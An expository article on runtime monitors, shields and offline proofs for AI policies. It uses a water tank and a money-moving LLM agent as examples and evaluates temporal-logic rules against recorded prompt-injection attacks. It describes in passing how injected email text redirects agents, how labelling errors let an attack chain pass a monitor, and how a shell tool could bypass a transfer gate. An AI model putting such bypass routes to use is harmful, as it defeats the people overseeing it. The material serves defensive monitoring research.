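# Runtime shields and temporal-logic monitors for AI policies: what they guarantee on observed runs and on unseen inputs

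## What a monitor, a shield and an offline proof each check

Runtime monitoring, shielding and offline verification are three ways of checking an AI policy against a written rule. A policy is whatever chooses the next action from the observations so far, such as a neural network that opens and closes a valve or a language-model agent that calls software tools. A monitor is a program that reads the events of a run one by one and reports whether the run satisfies the rule, violates it or does neither yet. A shield restricts or replaces the policy's actions. Engineers compute it before the run from the rule and an environment model, which describes how the world can respond to each action. Offline verification proves, before deployment, that a property holds for all inputs or behaviours in a stated set.

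A developer can truthfully call a policy "verified" after using a monitor, a shield or an offline proof. The word covers a single run for a monitor, every run in a modelled world for a shield, and every input in some set for an offline proof, so a buyer or regulator has to find out which method the developer used.

The rule is written as a specification, a formal statement of which traces are acceptable. A trace is the sequence of events recorded in one run, and a prefix is the part recorded so far. Raw data rarely arrive as events, so they usually have to be converted before they can be used in a formula. For example, a sensor reading of 63.2 litres becomes "level between 1 and 99", and a block of tool-call data becomes "transfer". This conversion is called labelling, and every verdict depends on it.

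### A water tank and an agent with a bank account

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank that holds at most 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and flows in, only while the inflow valve is open, at 1 to 2 litres per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, so a controller is trained to save energy instead of being programmed. Suppose the controller is a neural network that chooses once a second whether to open or close the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

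A trace of the tank is a sequence of pairs, one per second, each containing a label for the level and a valve action. Three labels are enough for Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the rule: below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

The other running example is a language-model agent that reads a user's messages and can call a tool that transfers money. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) define such an agent's trace as its user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The trace excludes the model's internal reasoning, which their monitors neither observe nor constrain. Some of the text the agent reads comes from strangers, and an instruction planted in an email can steer it into a series of calls that each look ordinary. A transfer may be harmful only because of where the payee's details came from.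 A useful rule for this agent therefore depends on earlier events, and the simplest is that no transfer may happen without an earlier approval.

### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

A property is a safety property if every violation occurs within some finite prefix of the trace and nothing that follows can undo it. In symbols, if a trace σ violates the property P, then σ has a finite prefix u such that uτ violates P for every continuation τ. The rule against overflow is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular second, when the level reaches 100 litres, and no later event can change that. The three-second valve rule is also a safety property, although checking it requires some memory of the preceding seconds.

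A property P is a liveness property if every finite trace u has some continuation τ such that uτ satisfies P. A common example is "the agent eventually answers every request". No finite log can prove a violation, because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent answers every request within sixty seconds", makes it a safety property, because a log that runs more than sixty seconds past a request without an answer proves a violation. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* makes the same point about access to shared resources, where a ban on denying access forever is not a safety property but a maximum waiting time is. Every property of traces is a conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and people often write practical requirements that contain both without noticing.

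Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events in a trace. Most of the rules relevant here can be written with four operators.

| Operator | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| always (G) | G (level < 100) | At every moment of the run the level is below 100 litres. |
| eventually (F) | F reply | The agent replies now or at some later moment. |
| until (U) | (¬transfer) U approval | An approval occurs at some moment, and no transfer occurs before it. |
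| once in the past (O) | G (transfer → O approval) | Whenever a transfer occurs, an approval occurred then or earlier. |

The last two formulas for the approval rule are not equivalent, and the difference matters when building a monitor. In its standard meaning, "until" requires the awaited event to happen. If nobody ever approves anything and the agent never transfers any money, the run violates the "until" formula even though nothing went wrong, and no finite prefix of the run is enough to show the violation. The "once in the past" formula accepts the same run and is a pure safety property.

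It still has a gap, because a single approval for any purpose permits every later transfer. Kekatos and colleagues use a richer logic with variables that can tie an approval to the thing approved. Their rule for irreversible actions requires that, at all times and for every action a, if a is destructive, then someone approved a in the past. They apply the same pattern to payments.

The tank needs one more operator, "next" (X), which refers to the following time step. Alshiekh and colleagues write its whole specification as follows:

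```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The third line requires a valve that is open now and closed one second later to stay closed for two more seconds, three in total. The fourth line requires a valve that is closed now and open one second later to stay open for just as long.

### Where the methods come from

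Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for stating properties of reactive and concurrent systems, as *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* recounts, and for two decades it was used mainly in proofs about models of such systems. Security researchers came to study running programs separately. In 2000 Schneider characterised the mechanisms, from firewalls to operating-system kernels, that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, and he proved that they can enforce only safety properties. His example, a two-state automaton, forbids sending a message after reading a file, a rule that would suit an email agent today. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his account. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, by Havelund and Rosu, gave an algorithm that turns an LTL formula about the past into a monitor whose running time grows linearly with the trace; the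 name "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop. Shields came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect circuits that were too complex to prove correct or whose supplier withheld the source code. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program, edited its actions or buffered them, and a circuit that must produce an output at every step can do none of these. Their shield corrects a wrong output immediately. Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward.

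### What each claim ranges over

| Method | The claim covers | The claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | one recorded trace | a faithful record and correct labelling |
| Shield | every trace of any policy under the shield | a correct environment model, and a shield that stays switched on |
| Offline proof | every input in a stated set, for one policy | a set that includes the inputs met in use |

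*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses automata theory to describe a monitor's task as deciding whether one given trace belongs to the set of acceptable traces. Model checking, the best-known automatic method of offline verification, has to decide whether all traces of a system model belong to that set. When the rules are nondeterministic finite automata, checking one trace needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, while checking all traces is among the hardest problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can be used on a language model as easily as on a thermostat. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* gives limited coverage as the drawback, since a million runs without a violation do not guarantee that the next run will be free of one.

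Even about the run in hand, a monitor may have less to report than one expects. Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts, true, false and inconclusive, and a rule of the form "always not p" can never earn "true" while the run continues, because the next event might break it. A careful monitor of the tank reports "undecided" every second until something goes wrong. Only when the run is over can one state that the whole trace satisfied the rule. (Monitoring a finished log also goes by the name "offline monitoring", which is easy to confuse with offline verification. Kekatos and colleagues' study is offline in the sense that they replayed recorded runs; they proved nothing about the agents that had produced them.)

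One of those recorded runs shows that a monitor's verdict can be correct even when the run is an attack. The run comes from STAC, a public collection of 483 attack sequences against tool-using agents, and consists of four calls: a database search, a read, a call named `confirm_for_deletion` and a deletion. The labelling step counted the third call as an approval. Because the approval came before the deletion, the trace satisfied the rule and the monitor raised no alarm.

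Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They judged that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

A shield supports a much wider claim than a monitor. Suppose the tank holds 96 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the network chooses to open it. A monitor reports no violation, because 96 is below 100. But the valve must now stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres flow in and possibly none flow out, so the tank can overflow unless the controller breaks the valve rule. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, since from 93 the level can reach at most 99. When the water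 runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The specification contains neither 93 nor 4; both follow from combining it with the flow rates.

A shield acts only on the run in progress, but its guarantee covers every run that its environment model allows. The common summary that shields, like monitors, "verify only observed executions" confuses when a shield acts with what its guarantee covers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* separates an offline phase, in which software computes the shield from a model and a safety property, from an online phase, in which the shield acts on a policy. The offline computation considers everything the modelled environment could do in reply to every action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trace the environment, the shield and the learner can produce together satisfies the specification,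 and that the shield always leaves the learner at least one permitted action. Schneider had defined his security monitors as mechanisms without information about alternative executions, which is the kind of information an environment model provides, and he left open how much power it would add.

The proof guarantees that, under the shield, a violation can occur only after the real environment has done something the model excludes. For example, if the pump delivers 3 litres per second but the model allows at most 2, the shield will permit an opening at 93 litres and the tank can reach 102 litres.

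The claim holds for any policy because the shield is synthesized without analysing one. Bloem and colleagues call this a generic shield, one that works for every design, including designs that are too large to analyse or that their owners keep secret. The network itself therefore stays unverified, and training under a shield may leave it less safe than it looks. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the training procedure can credit the resulting reward to the unsafe action the network proposed, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learned policy is then likely to include unsafe choices. If the procedure punishes the unsafe proposal instead, they still find no guarantee that the final policy is free of such choices. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the safety guarantee holds only while the shield is running.

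Enforcing the money-moving agent's approval rule takes less foresight than protecting the tank. The agent can break the rule only by making a transfer, so refusing the transfer is always possible and always keeps the rule, whatever the bank or the people writing emails do next. A gate, meaning a monitor that can refuse a proposed tool call before it executes, can therefore enforce this rule on every run without an environment model, provided that all transfers pass through the gate and approvals are labelled correctly. Refusing to act is not always safe for the tank, because water keeps draining out while the valve is shut and the controller is idle.

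Only an offline proof concerns the policy itself. For the tank, one might try to prove that this network outputs "close" for every level from 94 to 100 litres when the valve has been closed for at least three seconds. Success would remove one reason for having a shield, but the proof would apply only to this network and would no longer hold if the network were retrained. The proof also covers only the network's outputs. To conclude that the tank never overflows, an engineer has to include the flow rates and reason about what happens over successive seconds, so the conclusion again depends on the environment model.

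Size is the harder limit. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that methods for proving a network robust to small input changes work only when the network has few neurons or few input dimensions vary. They thought it unlikely that traditional verification would scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. The methods may well work for a valve controller that reads a few numbers. For the agent, someone would first have to specify a set of inputs that includes every email a stranger might send, then prove that a large language model satisfies some property on every input in that set. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, rates static verification of whole systems as currently impractical for pipelines that contain such a model, and treats runtime verification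 as complementary assurance rather than a replacement.

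## Writing a rule that a running system can check

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only has a finite prefix. Anyone writing a rule has to know which verdicts a prefix can support, because some sensible rules never produce a verdict.

### From a formula to a three-state monitor

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict on a prefix by considering everything that could follow it. For a finite prefix u and a formula φ:

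```
satisfied   if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ
violated    if uσ violates φ for every infinite continuation σ
undecided   otherwise
```

The first two verdicts are final, because any continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

The formula (¬transfer) W approval expresses the rule that the agent makes no transfer until someone approves. W is the weak until, which works like the standard until but does not require the awaited event to happen, so the formula accepts the same traces as G (transfer → O approval).

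Bauer and colleagues work through a very similar formula for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Their six-step construction works as follows for the transfer rule.

1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ. The negation states that a transfer occurs at some moment and no approval occurs then or earlier.
2. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for φ waits while neither event occurs, moves to a second state on an approval and stays there. It has no move for an unapproved transfer, so it gets stuck. The automaton for ¬φ also waits, moves to its second state on an unapproved transfer, and gets stuck on an approval.
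3. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept at least one infinite trace from there. All four states pass.
4. Treat both machines as automata on finite traces, with the states that passed as their accepting states. The automaton for φ now accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation keeps the rule, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts it exactly when some continuation breaks the rule.
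5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. An automaton that was stuck now moves to a rejecting state and stays there.
6. Run the two side by side as a single machine and merge equivalent states. The machine outputs "violated" once the automaton for φ rejects, "satisfied" once the automaton for ¬φ rejects, and "undecided" while both accept.

The result has three states.

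| Current state | On an approval | On a transfer without approval | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

After "lookup, read", the monitor reports "undecided". After "lookup, transfer", it reports "violated", and a later approval does not change that verdict. After "lookup, approval", it reports "satisfied" permanently, regardless of later transfers. A single call that the labelling step marks as both an approval and a transfer also satisfies the rule, which the rule's author probably did not intend.

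The standard "until" gives exactly the same three-state monitor, because the two formulas disagree only on a run with no approval and no transfer, and every finite prefix of that run is undecided under both. The choice between them matters when a log ends or when someone tries to prove the formula offline.

In the worst case, translating the formula into automata causes an exponential increase in size, and making the automata deterministic causes another. For some formulas, no smaller deterministic monitor exists. Monitors for practical rules are much smaller. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a public collection of specification patterns, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Their generator, the *LTL3 Tools*, is available online. If the deterministic machine is still too large, a monitor can store the set of states that the nondeterministic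 automata could be in and update that set at each event.

The construction reports a violation at the earliest possible event. This matters when the monitor is a gate, because a gate that reacts one event late has already let the transfer through. Some other algorithms report a violation only when they can derive it from the events so far using the formula's syntax. The formulas G p, G (p ∨ X false) and G (p ∨ F false) all mean that p always holds. When p fails, such an algorithm detects the violation of the first formula at once and the violation of the second one event later, but it never detects the violation of the third. Few people would write "F false" on purpose, but a program that generates formulas might.

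### Rules that never get a verdict

No finite prefix can violate or permanently satisfy "every request is eventually answered", which is G (request → F answer) in LTL, because a pending request may still be answered and a later one may not be. Every prefix is therefore undecided, and the six steps produce a monitor with a single state. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can reach a verdict, and a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the pattern collection, 43 gave a monitor whose only state is undecided. Generating the monitor is therefore an easy first test of whether a rule is monitorable.

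Finite-trace semantics gives a different answer because it evaluates the formula on a trace that ends. Dantas and colleagues define safety for an agent's plan this way because a plan is a finite sequence of actions. "Eventually" then means "before the end", so a finished session with an unanswered request violates the rule. While the session continues, however, the verdict can change with every event. It is false after a request, true after the answer, and false again after the next request. Bauer and colleagues reject two-valued verdicts for monitoring because a reader cannot tell whether a verdict is final or could still change. They also proposed a four-valued version that splits "undecided" according to whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now.

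The end of the trace also affects the operator "next". Suppose the water tank's log ends in the second that the valve closes. The specification requires the valve to stay closed for two more seconds, which the log does not contain. If "next" requires another event to exist, the log violates the specification even though the controller did nothing wrong. If "next" is true by default at the last event, the log satisfies the specification. Two tools that define "next" differently can therefore give different verdicts on the same log.

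For an agent that works in sessions, the author can make the end of the session an event and require that the session stay open while any request is unanswered. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by preventing the session from closing. It is weaker than the original rule, because an agent that neither answers nor closes the session never violates it. Alternatively, the author can set a deadline for answering each request.

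Published definitions of "monitorable" differ, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) ranks them by what they require of the monitor. The weakest requirement is soundness, which means that the monitor never gives a wrong verdict. A monitor that never gives a verdict is therefore sound for any rule. An informative monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run, and a persistently informative monitor can still reach one whatever has happened so far. A violation-complete monitor catches every violation.

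Their example is the rule that failure never occurs and success eventually does, (G ¬failure) ∧ (F success). A monitor can report a violation at the first failure, and until then a failure is always possible, so the rule has no ugly prefixes. But a run in which neither failure nor success ever occurs violates the rule without an alarm, so the monitor can stay silent for months while the agent never succeeds. For a safety property, a correct monitor raises an alarm on every violation, so its silence does show that the observed run has kept the rule so far.

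### From detecting violations to preventing them

Schneider proved that a mechanism that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. The proof shows that the mechanism's limits impose three conditions on the rule, and that any rule meeting them is a safety property. The mechanism observes only the current run, so the rule must classify each trace by itself. The mechanism cannot observe future events, so if it rejects a prefix, every extension of that prefix must be unacceptable too. It must also act after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable trace must have a finite prefix at which the mechanism can reject it.

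Without them, the mechanism cannot guarantee that the request rule is met. After a request, it can either halt the run, which leaves the request permanently unanswered, or let the run continue, in which case the request may still never be answered.

Halting cannot enforce every safety property. If an agent must answer a request within 60 seconds, halting it after 59 leaves the request unanswered, and no mechanism can stop the deadline from passing. Basin et al. therefore separated the events a mechanism can prevent, such as a tool call, from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Before promising enforcement, a developer should identify the event that completes a violation and check that the gate can prevent it.

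Besides halting the run, an edit automaton can suppress an action that the system attempts or insert one on the system's behalf, as Cassar (2018) explains in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. The rule that a receipt to the user eventually follows every transfer, G (transfer → F receipt), is a liveness property, so a mechanism that can only halt the run cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can hold the transfer back until the agent issues the receipt, then release both together. If the receipt never comes, the transfer never reaches the bank, and the trace that the bank and the user see still satisfies the rule.

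Holding actions back works for rules under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would be acceptable as complete runs. Ligatti and colleagues, who introduced edit automata, call these renewal properties. The method also assumes that the action can wait. Suppose an enforcer holds a transfer until the agent writes a receipt, but the receipt needs a reference number that the bank issues only after the transfer. The agent can never write the receipt, so the enforcer blocks a legitimate payment forever.

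Cassar requires an enforcer to be sound and transparent. A sound enforcer always produces a trace that satisfies the rule. A transparent one leaves a run that already satisfies the rule unchanged, or changes it only into an equivalent one. An enforcer that suppresses every tool call is sound for the approval rule, but it makes the agent useless. Cassar also objects to writing edit automata by hand, because the author must then decide where to suppress and insert actions as well as what the rule should be. For a class of safety formulas, Cassar generates an enforcer from the formula that only suppresses actions, and proves that it is deterministic, sound and transparent.

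### Rules that compare several runs

Schneider's condition that a rule must classify each trace on its own excludes some rules that matter for privacy. Suppose an agent can read the user's bank balance and also answers emails from strangers, and the user wants the replies to reveal nothing about the balance. Non-interference states this requirement precisely. In any two runs where the agent receives the same emails, it must send the same replies, even if the balance differs.

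```
for all traces σ, σ′ that the system can produce:
    emails(σ) = emails(σ′)  implies  replies(σ) = replies(σ′)
```

In two runs, an agent replies to the same email from a stranger. It offers a meeting on Tuesday when the balance is 50 euros and on Wednesday when the balance is 9,000 euros. Neither reply mentions money and neither trace is wrong by itself, but comparing them shows that the balance influenced the reply.

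No rule about single traces can express non-interference. A system that could produce only the Tuesday trace would satisfy non-interference, and so would one that could produce only the Wednesday trace, so the rule would have to accept both traces. It would then also accept a system that can produce both, even though that system violates non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider used the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of traces a system can produce, as opposed to a property, which each trace satisfies or violates on its own.

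A monitor that sees only one run therefore cannot in general determine whether a hyperproperty holds, but a developer can sometimes work around this. A monitor that stores earlier runs can catch a violation if two runs happen to have the same emails and different balances. The developer can also create such a pair by running a second copy of the agent with an invented balance and comparing the replies. Alternatively, the gate can enforce a stricter rule about single traces, such as Schneider's ban on sending a message after reading a file. Banning messages after the agent reads the balance prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless reply from then on.

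Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs with the same emails and the same balance can differ. The Tuesday and Wednesday replies would therefore no longer prove a leak. The requirement has to compare how probable each reply is under each balance, which takes many runs to check.

### Rules about data and time

The approval rule still ignores whom the approval was for and how long ago it came. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express both. "First-order" means that events carry data and that the formula can use variables for them. "Metric" means that the temporal operators carry time intervals. The rule that every transfer needs an approval for the same payee within the preceding 24 hours becomes:

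```
G ∀p ∀a ( transfer(p, a) → O[0,24h] approval(p) )
```

Here p is the payee, a is the amount, and O[0,24h] means "at some moment between now and 24 hours ago". The following trace has two violations.

| Time | Event | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | approval(Ann) | yes, no transfer occurs |
| Tuesday 09:00 | transfer(Ann, 200) | yes, the approval is 23 hours old |
| Tuesday 09:05 | transfer(Bob, 50) | no, nobody approved Bob |
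| Tuesday 11:00 | transfer(Ann, 10) | no, the approval is 25 hours old |

A monitor with a fixed number of states can no longer check this rule, because new payees can appear at any time. The monitor can instead store the time of each payee's latest approval and delete entries older than 24 hours. Its memory use then grows with the number of payees approved in a day. Without the time limit, it would have to store every payee ever approved. The rule also doesn't limit the amount transferred, and one approval covers any number of transfers over the next 24 hours. If a limit on either matters, the rule's author has to add it.

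MFOTL can also set time limits on future events, as in "the agent reports every transfer within an hour". A monitor may have to wait the full hour for the verdict on a transfer, so rules about the past are better for a gate that has to decide immediately. Bauer and colleagues extend their three-valued monitors to a timed version of LTL, which can also express time limits such as the 24 hours but has no variable for the payee.

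In practice, variables matter as much as the sequence of events. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop. In one task, a customer asked for a refund on someone else's order. An agent running under an existing rule system, AgentSpec, authenticated the customer correctly and then tried to open the other person's order. It made the calls in the right sequence but with the wrong data. Kamath and colleagues' own system, Agent-C, uses a rule language close to LTL with variables. Its rule for opening an order requires that an earlier customer lookup succeeded and that the customer found owns the order.

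### When the formula is wrong

Constructing a monitor correctly guarantees that it checks the formula, but not that the formula means what its author intended. People write policies in English, and developers increasingly use language models to translate them into formulas.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that, on one benchmark of translation from English into a planning language, GPT-4o without special training got the meaning right only 24.8% of the time, and the best model fine-tuned for the task only 34.2%. The benchmark, from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), contains 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct translation. Each translation gives the starting state and the goal of a planning problem, for example which blocks stand on which others now and which should at the end. Because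 many different texts can describe the same problem, Zuo and colleagues convert the model's translation and the correct one into graphs, add every fact that the goal implies, and test whether the graphs match.

Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the same problem as the English text. A developer who checked only those first two things would have accepted most of the wrong translations.

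These percentages are a poor estimate of how often a model gets a safety rule wrong today. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and stronger ones have followed. The benchmark covers three artificial domains, and many of its problems contain more than forty facts, any of which can make the translation wrong. A typical safety rule is only a line or two long. Dantas and colleagues report the same pattern for translation into temporal logic, though with less precise numbers. Leading models produce grammatical formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study they reviewed reports a semantic error rate below 10% across open-ended tasks. A wrong formula can do more harm than a missing one, because the monitor then reports "no violation" and people believe it.

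Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that frontier models can translate policies into formal rules, making Agent-C usable by non-experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's written policy, descriptions of the tools, a worked example and a list of the facts a rule may look up, and asked it to write the Agent-C rules. Under those rules, an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, complied with the policy in 100% of runs and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same results as under the handwritten rules.

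The test was much easier to pass than Planetarium's because it compared the agent's behaviour on a set of tasks rather than the meaning of the rules. The tasks were also benign. Customers mostly asked about their own orders, so a rule that was too permissive did no damage. Kamath and colleagues had written 17 adversarial tasks for the same shop, including attempts to change other people's orders, but they report no results for the machine-written rules on those tasks.

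Kamath and colleagues print a machine-written rule that illustrates the risk. It governs the tool that shows a customer's details and begins with six conditions joined by "or". Each has the form "if the agent cancels an order, it must have looked up the customer's details first", with a different action each time. Such a condition holds automatically in a run where the agent never takes that action. The group rules out almost nothing, because it can fail only in a run that contains all six actions. The rule also requires an earlier successful customer lookup but accepts any customer number, while the handwritten version requires the number that the lookup returned. Read literally, the machine-written rule lets Sophia Hernandez identify herself and then see someone else's details. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct and describe the additional conditions as checks that the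 rules for other tools already cover.

Both results are consistent with a model that usually writes plausible rules but sometimes leaves out the part that matters. Dantas and colleagues recommend having the model ask the user about ambiguous wording, or splitting a long requirement into simpler parts, but note that neither guarantees the right meaning. Whoever writes the rule can also write short traces with known verdicts before seeing the formula, and should include some that must fail. For the shop, one of these would show a customer who identifies herself correctly and then asks for another customer's details.

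With LTL, software can also compare two candidate formulas φ and ψ. It builds the Büchi automaton for φ ∧ ¬ψ, searches for a trace the automaton accepts, and then does the same for ψ ∧ ¬φ. Any trace it finds is a run on which the candidates disagree, and someone who cannot read the formulas can still decide whether that run should be allowed. When one candidate uses the weak "until" and the other uses the standard "until", the search returns a run in which the agent looks things up forever and nobody approves or transfers anything.

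## Recording a trace that the monitor can trust

A monitor checks a recorded trace. Its verdict applies to what the agent did only if the trace includes every relevant action, the labels match what happened, and the earlier events that the rule relies on are genuine. A proof that the monitor evaluates its formula correctly does not establish any of these conditions.

The water tank shows how each can fail. If a technician opens the valve by hand, the trace contains no event for it. If the labelling step rounds readings down, it labels 99.6 litres as "between 1 and 99". If the level sensor sticks at 50 litres, the monitor reports no violation while the tank overflows.

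### Actions outside the log

Complete mediation is the security requirement that every access to a resource goes through the mechanism that checks it. The approval rule for the bank agent depends on this requirement. If the agent also has a tool that runs shell commands, it could use that tool to send a payment request directly to the bank's web interface, and the trace would contain a shell command but no transfer. A browser tool or a second agent with its own bank login creates the same problem.

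Searching shell commands for payment requests is unreliable, because a program can write the same request in many ways. A sounder design gives the bank credentials only to the component that records and forwards transfers, not to the agent. The developer can test this by comparing the trace with the bank statement. Any payment on the statement without a matching event in the trace bypassed that component.

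The recording component should also store the log where the agent cannot write to it. It should record results as well as calls, because an approval rule may need to treat a call that the bank rejected differently from a completed transfer.

### Five rules replayed over recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured how far existing records of agent behaviour support rules about past events. They replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL. AgentDojo contains runs in which an agent carries out banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while exposed to text planted to redirect it, and each run is labelled with whether the attack succeeded. STAC contains the 483 attack chains described earlier, each ending in a harmful call. R-Judge contains 571 agent records that its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

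The five rules all have the form of the approval rule: a risky action requires an earlier approval. Each covers one class of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a configuration.

The AgentDojo figures below are for runs by GPT-4o without any defence.

| Recorded runs | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
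| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The STAC figure counts only alarms on the final harmful call. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo supplies undefended runs, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

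The rules raise alarms on 29.3% of benign runs, which makes them hard to use. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, and the AgentDojo rates held, only about one alarm in 420 would come from an attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules unsuitable for blocking calls and suggest using them to select runs for human review, but reviewers would still have to check nearly a third of benign runs.

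The rules performed this way because the records lacked the history that the rules refer to. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so a rule against "a transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. In effect, the rules only checked the type of action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 19 of the 24 benign runs, because users and attackers both wanted to move money.

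In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. But that figure includes alarms on any risky action, so some of the early alarms may have concerned a legitimate part of the user's task.

MonPoly flagged 347 of the STAC chains and missed the other 136 because the labelling step produced no event for their final actions. Those actions, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar entry, belong to none of the five classes, so no monitor could have flagged the chains. Kekatos and colleagues checked the result with their own reference program, with a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and with DejaVu, an independently developed monitor. All three flagged the same 347 chains, but they read the same labelled events as MonPoly, so their agreement could not reveal a missing event or a wrong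 label.

Most unsafe records in R-Judge are harmful because of what a text contains, such as private information or bad advice, which a rule about the order of tool calls cannot detect. Such rules do suit some records, including one in which an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules flagged it. Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a rule requiring consent before any permanent grant of access. MonPoly reported the violation, and reported none after they added consent to the record before the grant.

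### Why the records contain no approvals

A user can approve an action only after the agent has proposed it. In AgentDojo, each run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The user has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes, so the logs contain no approvals for better parsing to recover.

STAC chains average 2.61 user messages, so a chain can include approvals. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 chains, and a strict search of the users' messages found permission-granting language in 39. In only 3 of those 39 chains, the language came before the harmful call, when it could have changed the verdict.

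Kekatos and colleagues then examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, an airline and retail customer service benchmark whose instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), a user gave permission before the agent made a change, each time in reply to an agent message with no tool call. Approvals are thus easy to find when the interaction allows for them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many the approval rules would detect on such records.

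AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge preserve the order of calls but have no real timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "an approval expires after 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test such rules, and MonPoly handled the time limits in them correctly. The test does not measure how often real agents act on expired approvals.

### Labelling errors

Kekatos and colleagues classified tool calls by searching the tool names for fragments such as "delete", "transfer" or "confirm", which is why a call named `confirm_for_deletion` was wrongly counted as an approval in the STAC chain. Their original list of approval fragments included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". As a result, 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting this error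 and a similar one raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

Under the rule G (transfer → O approval), an error in recording an approval does more damage than an error in recording a transfer, because one approval satisfies the rule for every later transfer.

| Labelling error | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| A real transfer gets no label | At most one violation goes unreported. |
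| A harmless call gets the label "transfer" | At most one false alarm occurs. |
| A real approval gets no label | Every later transfer causes a false alarm until another approval arrives. |
| A harmless call gets the label "approval" | No later transfer causes an alarm. |

A developer with limited time should therefore check the approval labels first, and preferably generate them from a dedicated confirmation button instead of inferring them from names or text.

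More accurate labels do not fix a rule that lacks the history it needs. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand and found that the keyword method had assigned exactly the right class to 47. Using the hand labels raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of benign runs with an alarm from 29.3% to 43.9%. The corrected labels identified more risky actions, many of which were part of legitimate work.

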